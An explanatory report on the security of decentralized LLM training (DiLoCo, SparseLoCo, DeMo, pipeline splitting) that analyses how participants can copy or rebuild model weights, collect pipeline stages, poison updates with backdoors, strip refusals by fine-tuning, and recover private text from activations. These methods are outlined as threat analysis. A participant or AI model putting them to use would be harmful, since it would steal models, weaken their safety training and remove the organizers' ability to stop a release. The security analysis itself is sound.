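# Security of decentralized AI training across the open internet

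## How a model is trained over the open internet

Decentralized training trains one AI model on computers that belong to many owners and exchange results over ordinary internet connections. Companies normally train large language models in data centers where one company owns every machine and special cables connect them. A decentralized run also has organizers, but much of the hardware can belong to participants, who are people or organizations that lend machines to a run they do not own. Since 2024, a few startups, including Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Pluralis Research and Covenant AI, have trained models with 7.5 to 72 billion parameters this way.

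Pooling machines over the open internet gives a project access to hardware that no small company could buy. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) argue in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* that the rising cost of training concentrates AI in a few companies and states, and that pooled machines could counter this. But the organizers hand part of the work, and usually a full copy of the model, to people they may know nothing about. How much harm those people can do depends on what they hold and send.

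### A training step, and why home connections are too slow

A language model consists of layers of numbers called weights, or parameters. It takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a probability for every possible next token. In one training step, a machine runs a batch of text through the model and computes the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted the tokens that came next. The machine then works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight to increase the loss fastest. An optimizer, a formula such as the widely used AdamW, moves every weight slightly in the opposite direction. A large training run repeats this step hundreds of thousands of times.

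The simplest way to share the work is data parallelism. Every participant trains a full copy of the model on different data, and after each step they average their gradients so that the copies stay identical. The gradient is as large as the model. Data centers can exchange gradients of this size because their links carry up to 3.2 terabits per second. The servers in INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect's first large run, had connections of between 500 megabits and 4 gigabits per second, and a typical home connection uploads at about 60 megabits per second.

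The research institute Epoch AI, in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), worked out what this would mean for a model like DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters. At 32 bits per parameter, sending and receiving one update takes

$$\frac{2 \times 671 \text{ billion} \times 32 \text{ bits}}{60 \text{ million bits per second}} \approx 8 \text{ days}.$$

DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates. If each update took eight days, the run would last about 5,000 years. A model could have at most 600 million parameters if it had to synchronize in under ten minutes over the same connection.

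Participants can get around this by synchronizing less often and by sending less when they do. The large runs do both, in differing proportions.

### One round of DiLoCo

The standard method for synchronizing less often is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Douillard, Feng and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind (*DiLoCo*, 2023). With $k$ participants, round $t$ starts from the shared weights $\theta^{(t-1)}$ and goes as follows.

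1. Each participant $i$ copies the shared weights: $\theta_i^{(t)} \leftarrow \theta^{(t-1)}$.
2. Each participant runs $H$ ordinary training steps on its own share of the data, with AdamW as the optimizer. These are the inner steps, and nobody communicates while they last.
3. Each participant subtracts its new weights from the old shared ones and sends the difference, called the pseudo-gradient: $\delta_i^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \theta_i^{(t)}$.
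4. The participants average the pseudo-gradients: $\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \delta_i^{(t)}$.
5. A second optimizer takes the outer step, which produces the new shared weights: $\theta^{(t)} = \text{OuterOpt}(\theta^{(t-1)}, \Delta^{(t)})$.

If the outer step simply subtracted $\Delta^{(t)}$, the new weights would be the plain average of everyone's weights. Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, which also carries forward some of the movement from earlier rounds.

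The main test of DiLoCo used eight participants, a model of 150 million parameters and $H = 500$ inner steps between communications. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better). Ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of computation reached 15.30 and communicated 500 times as often. Increasing the number of inner steps from 50 to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. Later measurements, which Epoch AI cites, are less favorable. They show that going from one participant to eight reduces quality about as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. A naive extrapolation suggests 10,000 participants would need six times the compute of a centralized run.

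INTELLECT-1 used the method to train a model with 10 billion parameters. Jaghouar and colleagues chose a cautious 100 inner steps, which took a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips about 38 minutes. Averaging then took a median of 103 seconds when all the servers were in the United States and 469 seconds when they spanned three continents. A new participant downloaded the current checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, directly from another participant. This took 30 to 60 minutes, during which everyone else paused. Training remained stable when servers joined or left gradually, but when four of twelve dropped out together, it became unstable and the organizers went back to an earlier checkpoint.

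The other participants see only the pseudo-gradient that results from a participant's inner steps. They cannot tell from it alone which data the participant used, or whether the participant ran the steps at all.

### Sending less each time

The easiest way to reduce traffic is to send numbers with fewer bits. INTELLECT-1's software rounded each value of the pseudo-gradient to one of 256 levels, so that it fit in 8 bits instead of 32. Combined with synchronizing only once every 100 inner steps, this fourfold reduction gives the 400-fold reduction in traffic that Jaghouar and colleagues report.

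Top-$k$ sparsification, which means sending only the largest values, saves more bandwidth. If participants discard the rest, information is lost for good, because a weight that needs many small changes never receives them. With error feedback, each participant instead keeps the values it did not send and adds them to the next round's pseudo-gradient, so small changes accumulate until they are large enough to send.

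SparseLoCo, the optimizer behind Covenant AI's 72-billion-parameter model, combines all of this with DiLoCo's inner steps. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, give formulas that come to the following for participant $r$ in round $t$:

$$\Delta_r^{(t)} = \theta^{(t)} - \theta_r^{(t,H)}$$

$$a_r^{(t)} = \Delta_r^{(t)} + \beta e_r^{(t)}$$

$$\widehat{\Delta}_r^{(t)} = Q\big(\text{Top-}k(a_r^{(t)})\big)$$

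$$e_r^{(t+1)} = a_r^{(t)} - \widehat{\Delta}_r^{(t)}$$

The first line is the ordinary pseudo-gradient after $H$ inner steps. In the second, the participant adds its store of unsent changes $e_r$, shrunk slightly by $\beta = 0.95$, to get the total $a_r$. It then picks the largest values of that total, rounds them with $Q$ and sends them. The last line puts whatever is left over back into the store. All $R$ participants whose updates count in that round then apply the same outer step,

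$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \alpha \, \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r} \widehat{\Delta}_r^{(t)},$$

with $\alpha = 1$ for most of the run and 0.65 near the end, after progress had stalled.

In Covenant-72B, the software split the weights into chunks of 4,096 and sent the 64 largest values from each. Each value took 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position in the chunk. A chunk therefore took 896 bits, about 1/146 of the 131,072 bits needed to send it in full at 32 bits per value. In each round, participants computed 30 inner steps in 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds on communication, although the model was seven times the size of INTELLECT-1. Lidin and colleagues also give limits of 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. The participants' links were probably faster, because a compressed update is about 2 gigabytes and would take well over two minutes to upload at 110 megabits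 per second.

### DeMo and DisTrO

Nous Research went the other way. Its participants still communicate at every step, and compression does nearly all the work. The method is DeMo, or decoupled momentum optimization, by Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024), in *DeMo*. Many optimizers keep a momentum, a running total of past gradients that smooths out the noise of single batches. In ordinary data parallelism all participants share the same gradients and so the same momentum. DeMo lets each participant build up its own:

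$$M_t^i = \beta M_{t-1}^i + G_t^i$$

Here $G_t^i$ is participant $i$'s gradient at step $t$. The participant cuts its momentum $M_t^i$ into blocks and applies the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG uses to turn an image into waves of different frequencies. It sends the $k$ strongest components of each block and subtracts some or all of what it sent from the momentum. The remainder stays in the momentum for later steps, so error feedback needs no extra memory. Each participant adds up the components it receives, reverses the transform and updates the weights.

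Without the subtraction, participants kept sending nearly the same components at every step, and training got worse. A model of about a billion parameters trained with the subtraction scored slightly better on three standard benchmarks than one that Peng and colleagues trained with AdamW. Each chip sent 55 megabytes per step, compared with 2,417 for AdamW. For a 300-million-parameter model, the method reduced the data sent by a factor of 85 with no loss of accuracy. These experiments used 64 chips and were far smaller than the runs that followed.

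DisTrO is Nous's name for the family of optimizers that grew out of DeMo, and Psyche is the network that runs them. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes two changes. Participants now start the next step without waiting for each other's results, and apply the results of step 0 during step 2. They can also send only the sign of each component, which reduces traffic by a further factor of three. Participants never average their complete weights, so their copies of the model differ very slightly. This matters for security because two honest machines with the same data will not produce exactly the same update.

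### Dividing the model, or only the generating

Pipeline parallelism splits the model's layers into a chain of stages, and each participant holds one stage. The first stage processes a batch of text and passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the second, and so on to the end. The gradients then travel back along the chain. This lets a single consumer graphics card help train a model far too large for its memory. But the stages have to exchange data within every step, so the activations must be heavily compressed. Pluralis Research's Protocol Models method confines them to a small subspace, which makes them up to 100 times smaller. Communication also takes up a smaller share of the time in wider models, because traffic grows in proportion to the width while computation grows with its square. Several machines hold copies of each stage so that training can continue if one drops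 out, and these copies synchronize their weights. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports a test by the company Macrocosmos with 16 stages and three copies of each. Compression cut the activations from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes, and the system trained at about 65% of the speed of machines placed side by side.

Asynchronous reinforcement learning suits the internet better still. Reinforcement learning usually comes after a model has learned from ordinary text. The model generates many answers to a problem, called rollouts, a program scores them, and a training step makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Generating the answers takes most of the machine time, and participants can do it separately. In the asynchronous version, they use a checkpoint that is a few steps old, often two to five, so they can keep generating while newer weights are being sent. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 improved an existing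 32-billion-parameter model, QwQ-32B, with rollouts from more than 800 machines, which used four times the compute of the machines doing the training. The participants received weights and sent back text, so they could influence the model only through their answers. The technical report *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes both the system that broadcasts the weights and TOPLOC, a method for checking rollouts from untrusted machines.

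### The main runs

The organizers of a permissioned run choose who may join, while a permissionless run is open to anyone who meets the technical requirements.

| Run | Size | Training tokens | Participants | Who could join | What each held | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10B | 1T | Up to 14 servers at once, from 30 providers | Permissioned | Whole model | Jaghouar and colleagues |
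| Consilience, on Psyche (2025) | 40B | 1.2T at the checkpoint tested; 20T planned | Number not given | Permissioned | Whole model | Lidin and colleagues; Nous Research |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32B | Reinforcement learning on an existing model | More than 800 machines | Permissionless for rollouts | Whole model | Epoch AI; *INTELLECT-2* |
| Pluralis's runs (2025–26) | 7.5B, 8B and 13B | 36.6B, 531.8B and 62.4B | 61 machines at one point in the 8B run | Permissionless | One stage | Pluralis Research |
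| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72B | 1.1T | At least 70 over the run, 16.9 per round on average | Permissionless | Whole model | Lidin and colleagues |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100B | 1.1B | 48 rented chips in five US data centers | Nobody outside the project | One of 16 stages | Cruz |

Some of these runs are less open than the word "permissionless" suggests. To join Covenant-72B, a participant needed eight Nvidia B200 chips, which Cruz prices at about $50 an hour, and a scoring system named Gauntlet determined whose updates were used in each round. Pluralis requires much less hardware, and its overview page, *What is Agora?*, describes swarms that mix home computers with rented servers. In a snapshot of the dashboard for its 8B run, however, Pluralis itself supplied 92% of the computing power and outside contributors supplied 8%. So far, large open runs have involved dozens of well-equipped participants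 rather than thousands of hobbyists. INTELLECT-2 had far more machines, but they only generated text.

Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that open participation can produce a usable model. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in its own data centers on nearly twice as many tokens. The models also differ in data and training recipe, so the comparison is loose, and LLaMA-2 dates from 2023. The newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* (2026) described Covenant-72B as a standard model for 2023–24, perhaps a bit old-fashioned by 2026. The Consilience checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested scored only 24.2% on MMLU, about what guessing among four answers would give. Nous later announced in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that it was moving on to several other models.

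Orion-100B has more parameters than any other model in the table, but it was trained on a thousandth as many tokens as Covenant-72B. Macrocosmos stopped the training after about two days to save money, and Cruz presents it as a test of the system. None of the larger projects announced by December 2026 appears to have produced a fully trained model. The company 0G advertises DiLoCoX at 107 billion parameters, but as a training framework whose main reported result is a gain in speed. On Bittensor, the blockchain network that hosted Covenant-72B, a successor project called Teutonic promised a one-trillion-parameter model, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*. The model that Dendrite Holdings presents in *Teutonic-I 10B* has 10 billion parameters and came from a competition to improve a model rather than from the joint training described above.

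### What can go wrong

- A participant can copy the weights. In a data-parallel run this takes no break-in, since nobody can do the work without holding the whole model.
- A participant can poison the model with an update that damages it or plants a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only on a trigger. The outer step then spreads the change to every copy.
- Where the organizers pay for work, a participant can fake it, for instance by resubmitting someone else's update or by skipping most of the inner steps.
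- Outsiders and participants can attack the network by flooding it, cutting off honest machines or joining under many false identities. When Macrocosmos first opened its system to everyone, in June 2025, it collapsed almost immediately under a mix of overload and hostile attacks, as Cruz recounts.
- The coordinator, meaning the party or program that admits participants, assigns work and names the official checkpoint, can abuse that position. Control is already a matter of dispute: Covenant AI left Bittensor after its founder accused one of the network's co-founders of asserting personal authority over the project, as The Block reported in *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%*.

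## Why every participant receives the weights

A machine needs the model's weights to compute a gradient, because it has to run text through the model and then propagate the error back through it. A gradient computed with old weights shows how to improve the old model rather than the current one. In a data-parallel run, each participant computes gradients for the whole model, so the organizers have to give every participant a complete and current copy.

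Some organizers even check that participants' copies of the weights are up to date. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of Gauntlet, the scoring system that Covenant-72B later used. Each round, participants sent two values from every block of weights. A validator, a machine that checks or scores submissions, compared these values with its own copy to estimate how many updates each participant had missed. Anyone more than about three updates behind received a lower score and therefore less pay.

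### From the first download to the outer step

Someone who joins a run like Covenant-72B goes through the following steps.

1. The newcomer downloads a checkpoint. In the early version of Gauntlet, the validator with the largest deposit announced where to find it. A full copy now sits on the newcomer's disk as well as in the storage it came from.
2. The newcomer catches up by applying the updates that the others have made since that checkpoint.
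3. The newcomer loads the model and trains it for the inner steps. The software divides the weights among the eight chips of a server, but one participant controls all eight. The server also sets aside an unchanged copy of the shared weights, which it needs to work out the pseudo-gradient. During training it therefore holds two full models.
4. The newcomer uploads its compressed pseudo-gradient, downloads the updates that the validator selected and takes the outer step on its own server. It now has the next version of the model, at the same moment as everyone else, including the organizers.

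The other data-parallel runs differ mainly in where a newcomer gets its first copy. In INTELLECT-1, it came from another participant. According to Nous Research, some participants on Psyche upload the model to Hugging Face, a public model-sharing site, after each block of steps (500, for example). A newcomer can download it there or collect different layers from different participants.

More people hold the weights than contribute to them. In each round of Covenant-72B's training, an average of 24.4 participants submitted an update, but only 16.9 of those updates were used. The other participants needed the same copy of the model to produce theirs, and participants who left could keep their copies. Lidin and colleagues could count only account numbers, which sometimes change owners, so their figure of 70 participants is a minimum, and even the organizers don't know exactly how many people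 have held the model.

### Copying and rebuilding Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B has 72,747,327,488 parameters. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, a checkpoint takes up

$$72.75 \text{ billion} \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 145.5 \text{ GB},$$

and downloading it at 500 megabits per second takes

$$\frac{145.5 \text{ billion} \times 8 \text{ bits}}{500 \text{ million bits per second}} \approx 39 \text{ minutes}.$$

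Sending it on to someone else at 110 megabits per second would take about three hours. The file fits on an ordinary external drive.

The updates are much smaller. With 64 values of 14 bits from every 4,096 weights, an update comes to

$$\frac{72.75 \text{ billion}}{4{,}096} \times 64 \times 14 \text{ bits} \approx 15.9 \text{ billion bits} \approx 2 \text{ GB}$$

per participant per round. Since each participant leaves out 98% of the values, it may seem that someone who sees only the updates would miss most of what the model learns. But the shared model changes only through these compressed updates. Whatever a participant leaves out stays out of the shared weights too, until a later update includes it. If $\alpha_s$ is the size of the outer step in round $s$ and $R_s$ the number of updates that counted, the weights at any later round $T$ are

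$$\theta^{(T)} = \theta^{(t)} - \sum_{s=t}^{T-1} \frac{\alpha_s}{R_s} \sum_{r} \widehat{\Delta}_r^{(s)}.$$

Anyone who has the checkpoint from round $t$ and the updates since then can calculate this sum without any training or GPUs. Using a 16-bit checkpoint adds a small rounding error, which hardly matters for using the model. The average round lasted 21 minutes and produced about 34 GB of updates, so a connection of roughly 210 megabits per second would be enough to follow the whole run. Someone more than four rounds behind would download less data by getting a new checkpoint instead of the missed updates.

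The updates were also easy to get. Participants kept them in cloud storage whose location every other participant could see, and in the early version of Gauntlet, participants posted the keys needed to read the updates on the blockchain. A participant who had stopped contributing could presumably keep reading them. The organizers could not easily prevent this kind of rebuilding, because honest newcomers caught up the same way.

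The slight differences between participants' copies in DisTrO runs do not protect the model either, since Nous Research considers the copies practically the same.

### Reinforcement learning sends out the weights as well

A machine that only generates answers, or rollouts, still needs the whole model, because every new token passes through all the layers. In INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect kept the training on machines it trusted and had strangers generate the rollouts. Each broadcast sent these strangers 62 GB of weights and took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second. A firewall on the servers relaying the weights admitted only machines active in the run, but anyone with suitable hardware could join. Suitable hardware included consumer graphics cards, according to *INTELLECT-2*, whereas Covenant-72B required eight data center chips. Rollout generation can therefore expose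 a model to far more people than data-parallel training does.

The rollout machines received weights that were two or more steps old and did not need the optimizer's internal state, so a thief could not have resumed the training exactly where it stood. But the weights alone are enough to use the model or train it further. In this case there was little to steal, because INTELLECT-2 was trained from QwQ-32B, which was already public.

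Newer methods make the broadcasts much smaller, but recipients still get the full weights. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of the weights stay the same from one step to the next in the 16-bit format that rollout machines use. The training machines store the weights at 32 bits and adjust nearly all of them at every step. But reinforcement learning makes very small adjustments, and those smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight usually disappear when the software rounds to 16 bits. Their method, PULSESync, sends only the positions and new values of the weights that changed. In live runs over the internet with 7-billion-parameter models, an update took about 108 MB instead of 14 GB, and checksums confirmed that the rollout machines had rebuilt the weights bit for bit. *SparseRL-Sync*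 (2026) presents a similar exact method that sends about 100 times less data.

Smaller broadcasts also help a leaker. Over a home connection that uploads at 60 megabits per second, a leaker could pass on a new version of such a model in about 15 seconds instead of half an hour.

### Encryption, vetting and other remedies

INTELLECT-1 connected its servers through a virtual private network, which encrypted the traffic between them, and Psyche also encrypts its connections. Encryption stops an internet provider or an eavesdropper from copying the weights in transit, but participants can still copy them because their machines have to decrypt the weights before training. Some cryptographic methods compute on data that stays encrypted, or split a secret into shares that reveal nothing separately, but Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, judge the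 extra computation and communication prohibitive at this scale. Confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts a program's memory and proves which code is running, is a way to try to hide the weights from participants with less overhead.

Vetting reduces the number of people who hold the weights and keeps out those with a bad record. But a single leak is enough to expose the weights, and even an honest participant can be hacked. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a 2% chance of losing or leaking the weights during a run, independently of the others. With 30 holders, the number of providers in INTELLECT-1, the chance of at least one leak is $1 - 0.98^{30}$, or about 45%. With 70 holders, it is about 76%. Vetting is not an option in a permissionless run. Gauntlet, for example, required neither approval nor identification.

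Organizers also cannot detect theft by checking participants' work, because a participant who copies the weights and then trains honestly submits the same updates as one who did not copy them. INTELLECT-2 expelled machines that submitted bad rollouts, which cut them off from later checkpoints but left the earlier ones on their disks. Organizers could write software that deletes each checkpoint after use, but participants can change the software on their own machines.

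A contract such as a nondisclosure agreement gives a known company a reason to be careful, because it makes the company liable for damages if it is not. To collect damages, the organizers need to know who the participant is, prove who leaked the file, and find a court that will enforce the agreement. This can be hard even in a run with vetted participants, such as INTELLECT-1, which Jaghouar and colleagues trained on servers in five countries. Anonymous participants could put down a deposit instead, but the organizers would still have to detect the theft, and the deposit would have to be larger than the model's value to the thief.

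To be able to prove who leaked the weights, the organizers could watermark each participant's copy by changing a few weights slightly. This is hard to combine with the way these runs distribute weights. In INTELLECT-2, every rollout machine computed a SHA-256 checksum of its download, a short number that changes if even one bit of the file does, and compared it with a single value from the training machines. Individually marked copies would all have failed this check. The organizers could issue a separate checksum for each participant, but then the relay servers could no longer pass the same file to everyone. On Psyche, a newcomer who collected layers from several participants would end up with a mixture of their marks. Two participants could also compare their copies to find the differences and obscure the marks. Even a watermark that survived would identify the leaker only after the leak.

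The last option is to withhold the final phase of training, so that participants never receive the finished model. Covenant-72B shows roughly what this would protect. Near the end, the participants trained the model on 14.2 billion tokens of higher-quality data, which raised its MMLU score from 62.5% to 67.1%, although some easier tests got slightly worse. Covenant AI then fine-tuned it for conversation offline, without the participants, on another 14.8 billion tokens. Together, the two phases used less than 3% of all the tokens. If the organizers had done both in private, participants would still have had the model trained on the other 97% and could have finished it another way. The higher-quality phase lasted about 90 rounds, or 32 hours. At Cruz's price of $50 an hour per server, repeating it on 17 servers would cost less than $30,000. Organizers could protect more by doing more of the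 training themselves, but then less of the run would be decentralized.

Once a copy is out, none of these measures can bring it back. Anyone who holds a checkpoint can copy the file to an offline drive, and nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted. A participant in Covenant-72B would not need new hardware to use the model, since a server that can train it can also run it.

### If the weights will be public anyway

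Most of these projects do not try to keep their models secret. Nous Research describes its mission as "to open-source and distribute the world's best intelligence". Prime Intellect published INTELLECT-1's intermediate checkpoints along with its data and software, and Covenant AI released both intermediate and final checkpoints under an Apache license, which lets anyone use and modify them. There is little reason to steal weights that will soon be free. Exposing the weights has probably also done little harm so far because the models are not very advanced. If Covenant-72B is comparable to a model from 2023 or 2024, as Import AI suggests, people who want a capable model can download a better one.

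Still, participants have the model before the public does. Templar, the project behind the Covenant-72B run, reported in *checkpoint one* that its unfinished model already beat every completed large decentralized model on all the tests it used. Participants held that model while training continued. This advantage shrinks as organizers publish more often, and it is small on Psyche, where a new checkpoint can go online after every few hundred steps.

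Participants also receive versions of the model without safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests and usually comes near the end of training. This matters only if the organizers want to release just the finished version, rather than publishing the raw model too, as Nous planned to do with Consilience. Even then, withholding the raw model gives limited protection, because users can often remove the refusals from published weights with some further training.

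The most serious consequence is that the organizers can no longer cancel a release. A company that trains a model in its own data center can test it halfway through and lock the weights away if, for example, the model turns out to be good at designing biological weapons. In a data-parallel run, a couple of dozen participants already have the same version by the time anyone tests it. Stopping the joint training would not prevent them from using their copies or training them further with the same public software and data. Reinforcement learning gives organizers slightly more control, because their own machines produce each new version first and they could test it before broadcasting it. But in one of INTELLECT-2's two main experiments, a training step took about 22 minutes, and longer tests would have left machines idle.

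Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe this as a loss of "shutdownability". They point out that governments still have some control over ordinary open models, because running them at scale takes specialized chips that are mostly in large data centers. If a network without any central party both trained and ran a model, there might be no obvious place to intervene. No training network had reached that stage when they wrote. They also think governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay far behind the best ones and defenses improve. Covenant-72B was far behind, but if a later run caught up, its organizers might discover this only after the participants had the weights.

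Publishing the weights also makes it harder to earn back the cost of training, which can reach hundreds of millions of dollars for the largest models. Long and colleagues at Pluralis Research want to charge for access to the model and share the revenue among the people who trained it. That cannot work if every participant can run or sell the model independently, so Pluralis divides the model among them.

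## Splitting the model so that no participant holds all of it

In pipeline parallelism, each participant holds only one stage, which is a few consecutive layers of the model. A participant who copies everything on their machine gets a fragment that is useless without the rest. How well this protects the model depends mostly on how many machines one person can bring into the run and on who else keeps copies of the stages.

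### One batch, forward and back

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a public run of this kind, Pluralis-8B. Over 40 days, 330 contributors' machines and some of Pluralis's own trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters, split into seven stages. The first stage, the head, also contains the table that turns tokens into vectors. The last, the tail, also contains the layer that produces the next-token probabilities. The five in between are called body stages. Machines called workers hold the stages, and each stage has several copies. Machines called trainers hold no weights and carry the data between stages. A batch goes through the following steps.

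1. A trainer takes some text from its share of the dataset and sends it to a worker in the head. The worker runs the text through its layers and returns the activations.
2. The trainer saves these activations and passes them to a worker in the next stage, and so on down the line. It chooses workers by speed and current load, so the next batch may take a different path.
3. The tail worker computes the loss, for which it needs the actual next tokens.
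4. The trainer goes back through the same workers in reverse order. It sends each one the input it saved earlier and the gradient from the stage after it. The worker repeats its forward calculation, keeps the gradient for its own weights and returns the gradient for its input.
5. When the workers in a stage have processed 2,048 samples between them, each updates its own weights. Every 20 updates, they average 5% of their weights with the other workers in that stage, a different 5% each time.

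Weights and their gradients never pass from one stage to another.

| Role | Weights it holds | Data it sees |
|---|---|---|
| Head worker | First layers and token table | The training text |
| Body worker | One middle stage | Activations and gradients at its two boundaries |
| Tail worker | Last layers and output layer | Activations, and the tokens to be predicted |
| Trainer | None | The text, and activations and gradients at every boundary |

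The trainer sees the input and output of every stage, so whoever runs the trainers could try to train an imitation of each one.

Body workers probably see the text as well, because of the way Pluralis compresses activations. Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace Networks*, set out this method, which Pluralis also calls Protocol Models. Normally, each token's activations are a vector of $d$ numbers. The method constrains some of the weights during training so that, after the sender subtracts one fixed vector for the token and another for its position, the remainder lies in a space of only $k$ dimensions. The sender transmits those $k$ numbers, and the next stage rebuilds the full vector exactly:

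$$X = X_{\text{compressed}}\, U^{\top} + P + E[t]$$

Here $U$ is a matrix that all stages share, $P$ is the position vector, and $E[t]$ is the entry for token $t$ in a fixed table that every stage stores. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $k = 40$, this compression cuts traffic by a factor of about 100. Ramasinghe and colleagues tested it on an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 stages spread over four regions, with neighboring stages always in different regions. The model trained as fast as it did on machines in a single region, while the uncompressed version was 13 times slower.

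But a stage needs each token's ID to look up $E[t]$, so the participant holding it can read the training text. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026), which presents an alternative, lists this fixed addition at every stage among the method's drawbacks.

Hiding the tokens would not be enough to protect private text either. *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (2025) describes an attack by a participant who does all the work honestly but records the activations that arrive. The attacker uses activations from a stand-in model to train a second model that turns activations back into text. This second model recovered private fine-tuning data from the recorded activations, including some personal information word for word. Pluralis-8B had no private text to expose because it trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public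 dataset. A hospital training on patient records would have to assume that any stage holder could read them.

### Designs that split the model to save memory

Most pipeline systems divide the model because it does not fit on one machine, and their designers did not try to keep it secret. *SWARM Parallelism* (2023), by Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, describes one such system, on which both Pluralis and Macrocosmos built. Each machine can send its results to any machine in the next stage, so training can route around failures. A four-week test used 400 low-cost T4 chips to train a three-stage model with a billion parameters. Every five minutes, a machine from the least busy stage can move to the busiest one and download that stage's weights from its new neighbors. This keeps training fast, but a participant who saves each stage's weights before leaving it will gradually collect the model.

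IOTA, Macrocosmos's system, shares the weights even more widely. On the network it replaced, every participant had to fit an entire model on its own machines. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a central program, the orchestrator, instead assigns each newcomer a layer. Participants put their activations and weights in shared storage, and a "globally accessible database" lets the organizers trace what everyone did. At each full synchronization, participants upload the complete weights of their layers, and newcomers copy them. Validators also copy them to check a randomly chosen participant by repeating its work from the same state. A validator that saves these copies collects more of the model over time, and anyone who can read the whole store can assemble the full model without contributing anything.

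Macrocosmos trained Orion-100B on a later version of IOTA and divided the model's 90 transformer blocks into 16 stages to save money. As Cruz points out, a participant needs only one A100 chip, which costs $1.25 an hour, far less than a server for Covenant-72B. Keeping the model secret was not a goal of the run, since Macrocosmos provisioned all the machines and so held three copies of every stage.

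Pluralis does want secrecy, because it plans to charge for access to its models. Avraham and colleagues write that "no single party ever possesses the full weights", which may be true of the contributors, but Pluralis had everything it needed to put the model together. It ran the head and tail itself and let contributors join only the body stages. Its machines also worked in the body stages, where they calculated all the averages and saved the checkpoints that new contributors downloaded from cloud storage. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". Breaking into Pluralis's storage would probably be a better way to steal the model than joining the run.

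Pluralis has since removed one of these central points. It reports that in its 13-billion-parameter run of September 2026, participants passed activations directly to each other instead of through central trainers.

### How many machines an attacker needs

Suppose that an attacker, or a group of colluding participants, runs a share $p$ of the machines, and that the organizers place machines at random. The model has $S$ stages with $r$ copies of each. The attacker misses a particular stage only if all $r$ copies are on other people's machines, which has a probability of $(1-p)^r$. The chance of holding every stage at once is therefore

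$$\big(1-(1-p)^r\big)^S.$$

For a model with 16 stages, like Orion-100B, this gives:

| Attacker's share | 3 copies of each stage | 10 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Below one in a million | Below one in a million | Below one in a million |
| 10% | Below one in a million | 0.1% | 92% |
| 30% | 0.1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

Extra copies of each stage make training faster and more robust, but each copy gives an attacker another chance to obtain that stage. Pluralis reports that more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards took part in its earlier 7.5-billion-parameter run. If that many worked at the same time on a 16-stage model, each stage would have about 106 copies, and an attacker with 5% of the cards would have a 93% chance of holding at least one copy of every stage. Splitting the model into more stages does not help much when each stage has many copies. With ten copies per stage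 and an attacker who has 30% of the cards, doubling the number of stages to 32 only reduces the chance from 63% to 40%.

Real systems rarely place machines at random. Agora's admission program sends each newcomer to a stage that needs more machines, which keeps the pipeline balanced but also helps an attacker. If all 16 stages are equally full and an attacker adds 16 machines in a row, each machine goes to a different stage and the attacker holds the whole model. With random placement, this would happen only about once in a million tries. In Pluralis-8B, five well-timed machines could have covered all the body stages.

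The organizers could also protect the model by controlling which machines run each stage. Long and colleagues suggest confining all of a participant's machines to one stage, so that an attacker needs a separate identity for each stage. This protection is only as strong as the organizers' checks on fake identities. The organizers could instead keep one or more stages on their own machines, as Pluralis did with the head and tail. Contributors then cannot collect every stage, however many machines they bring, but keeping the model secret depends on the organizers not being hacked.

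### Collecting the stages over time

An attacker does not need to hold every stage at the same moment. Pluralis-8B recorded 669 arrivals and 607 departures, and each new arrival could have been the same person coming back for another stage. If the organizers reassign the machines at random $T$ times and the attacker saves every stage it receives, the chance of a complete set rises to

$$\big(1-(1-p)^{rT}\big)^S.$$

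With 16 stages and three copies of each, an attacker with 1% of the machines has almost no chance of holding every stage at any one moment. But the chance that it has held each stage at least once is 45% after 100 reassignments and 96% after 200.

Stages that the attacker saved at different times during training do not fit together perfectly, because the weights keep changing. But the weights change less towards the end of training, and not at all once the model is finished and participants are running it for customers.

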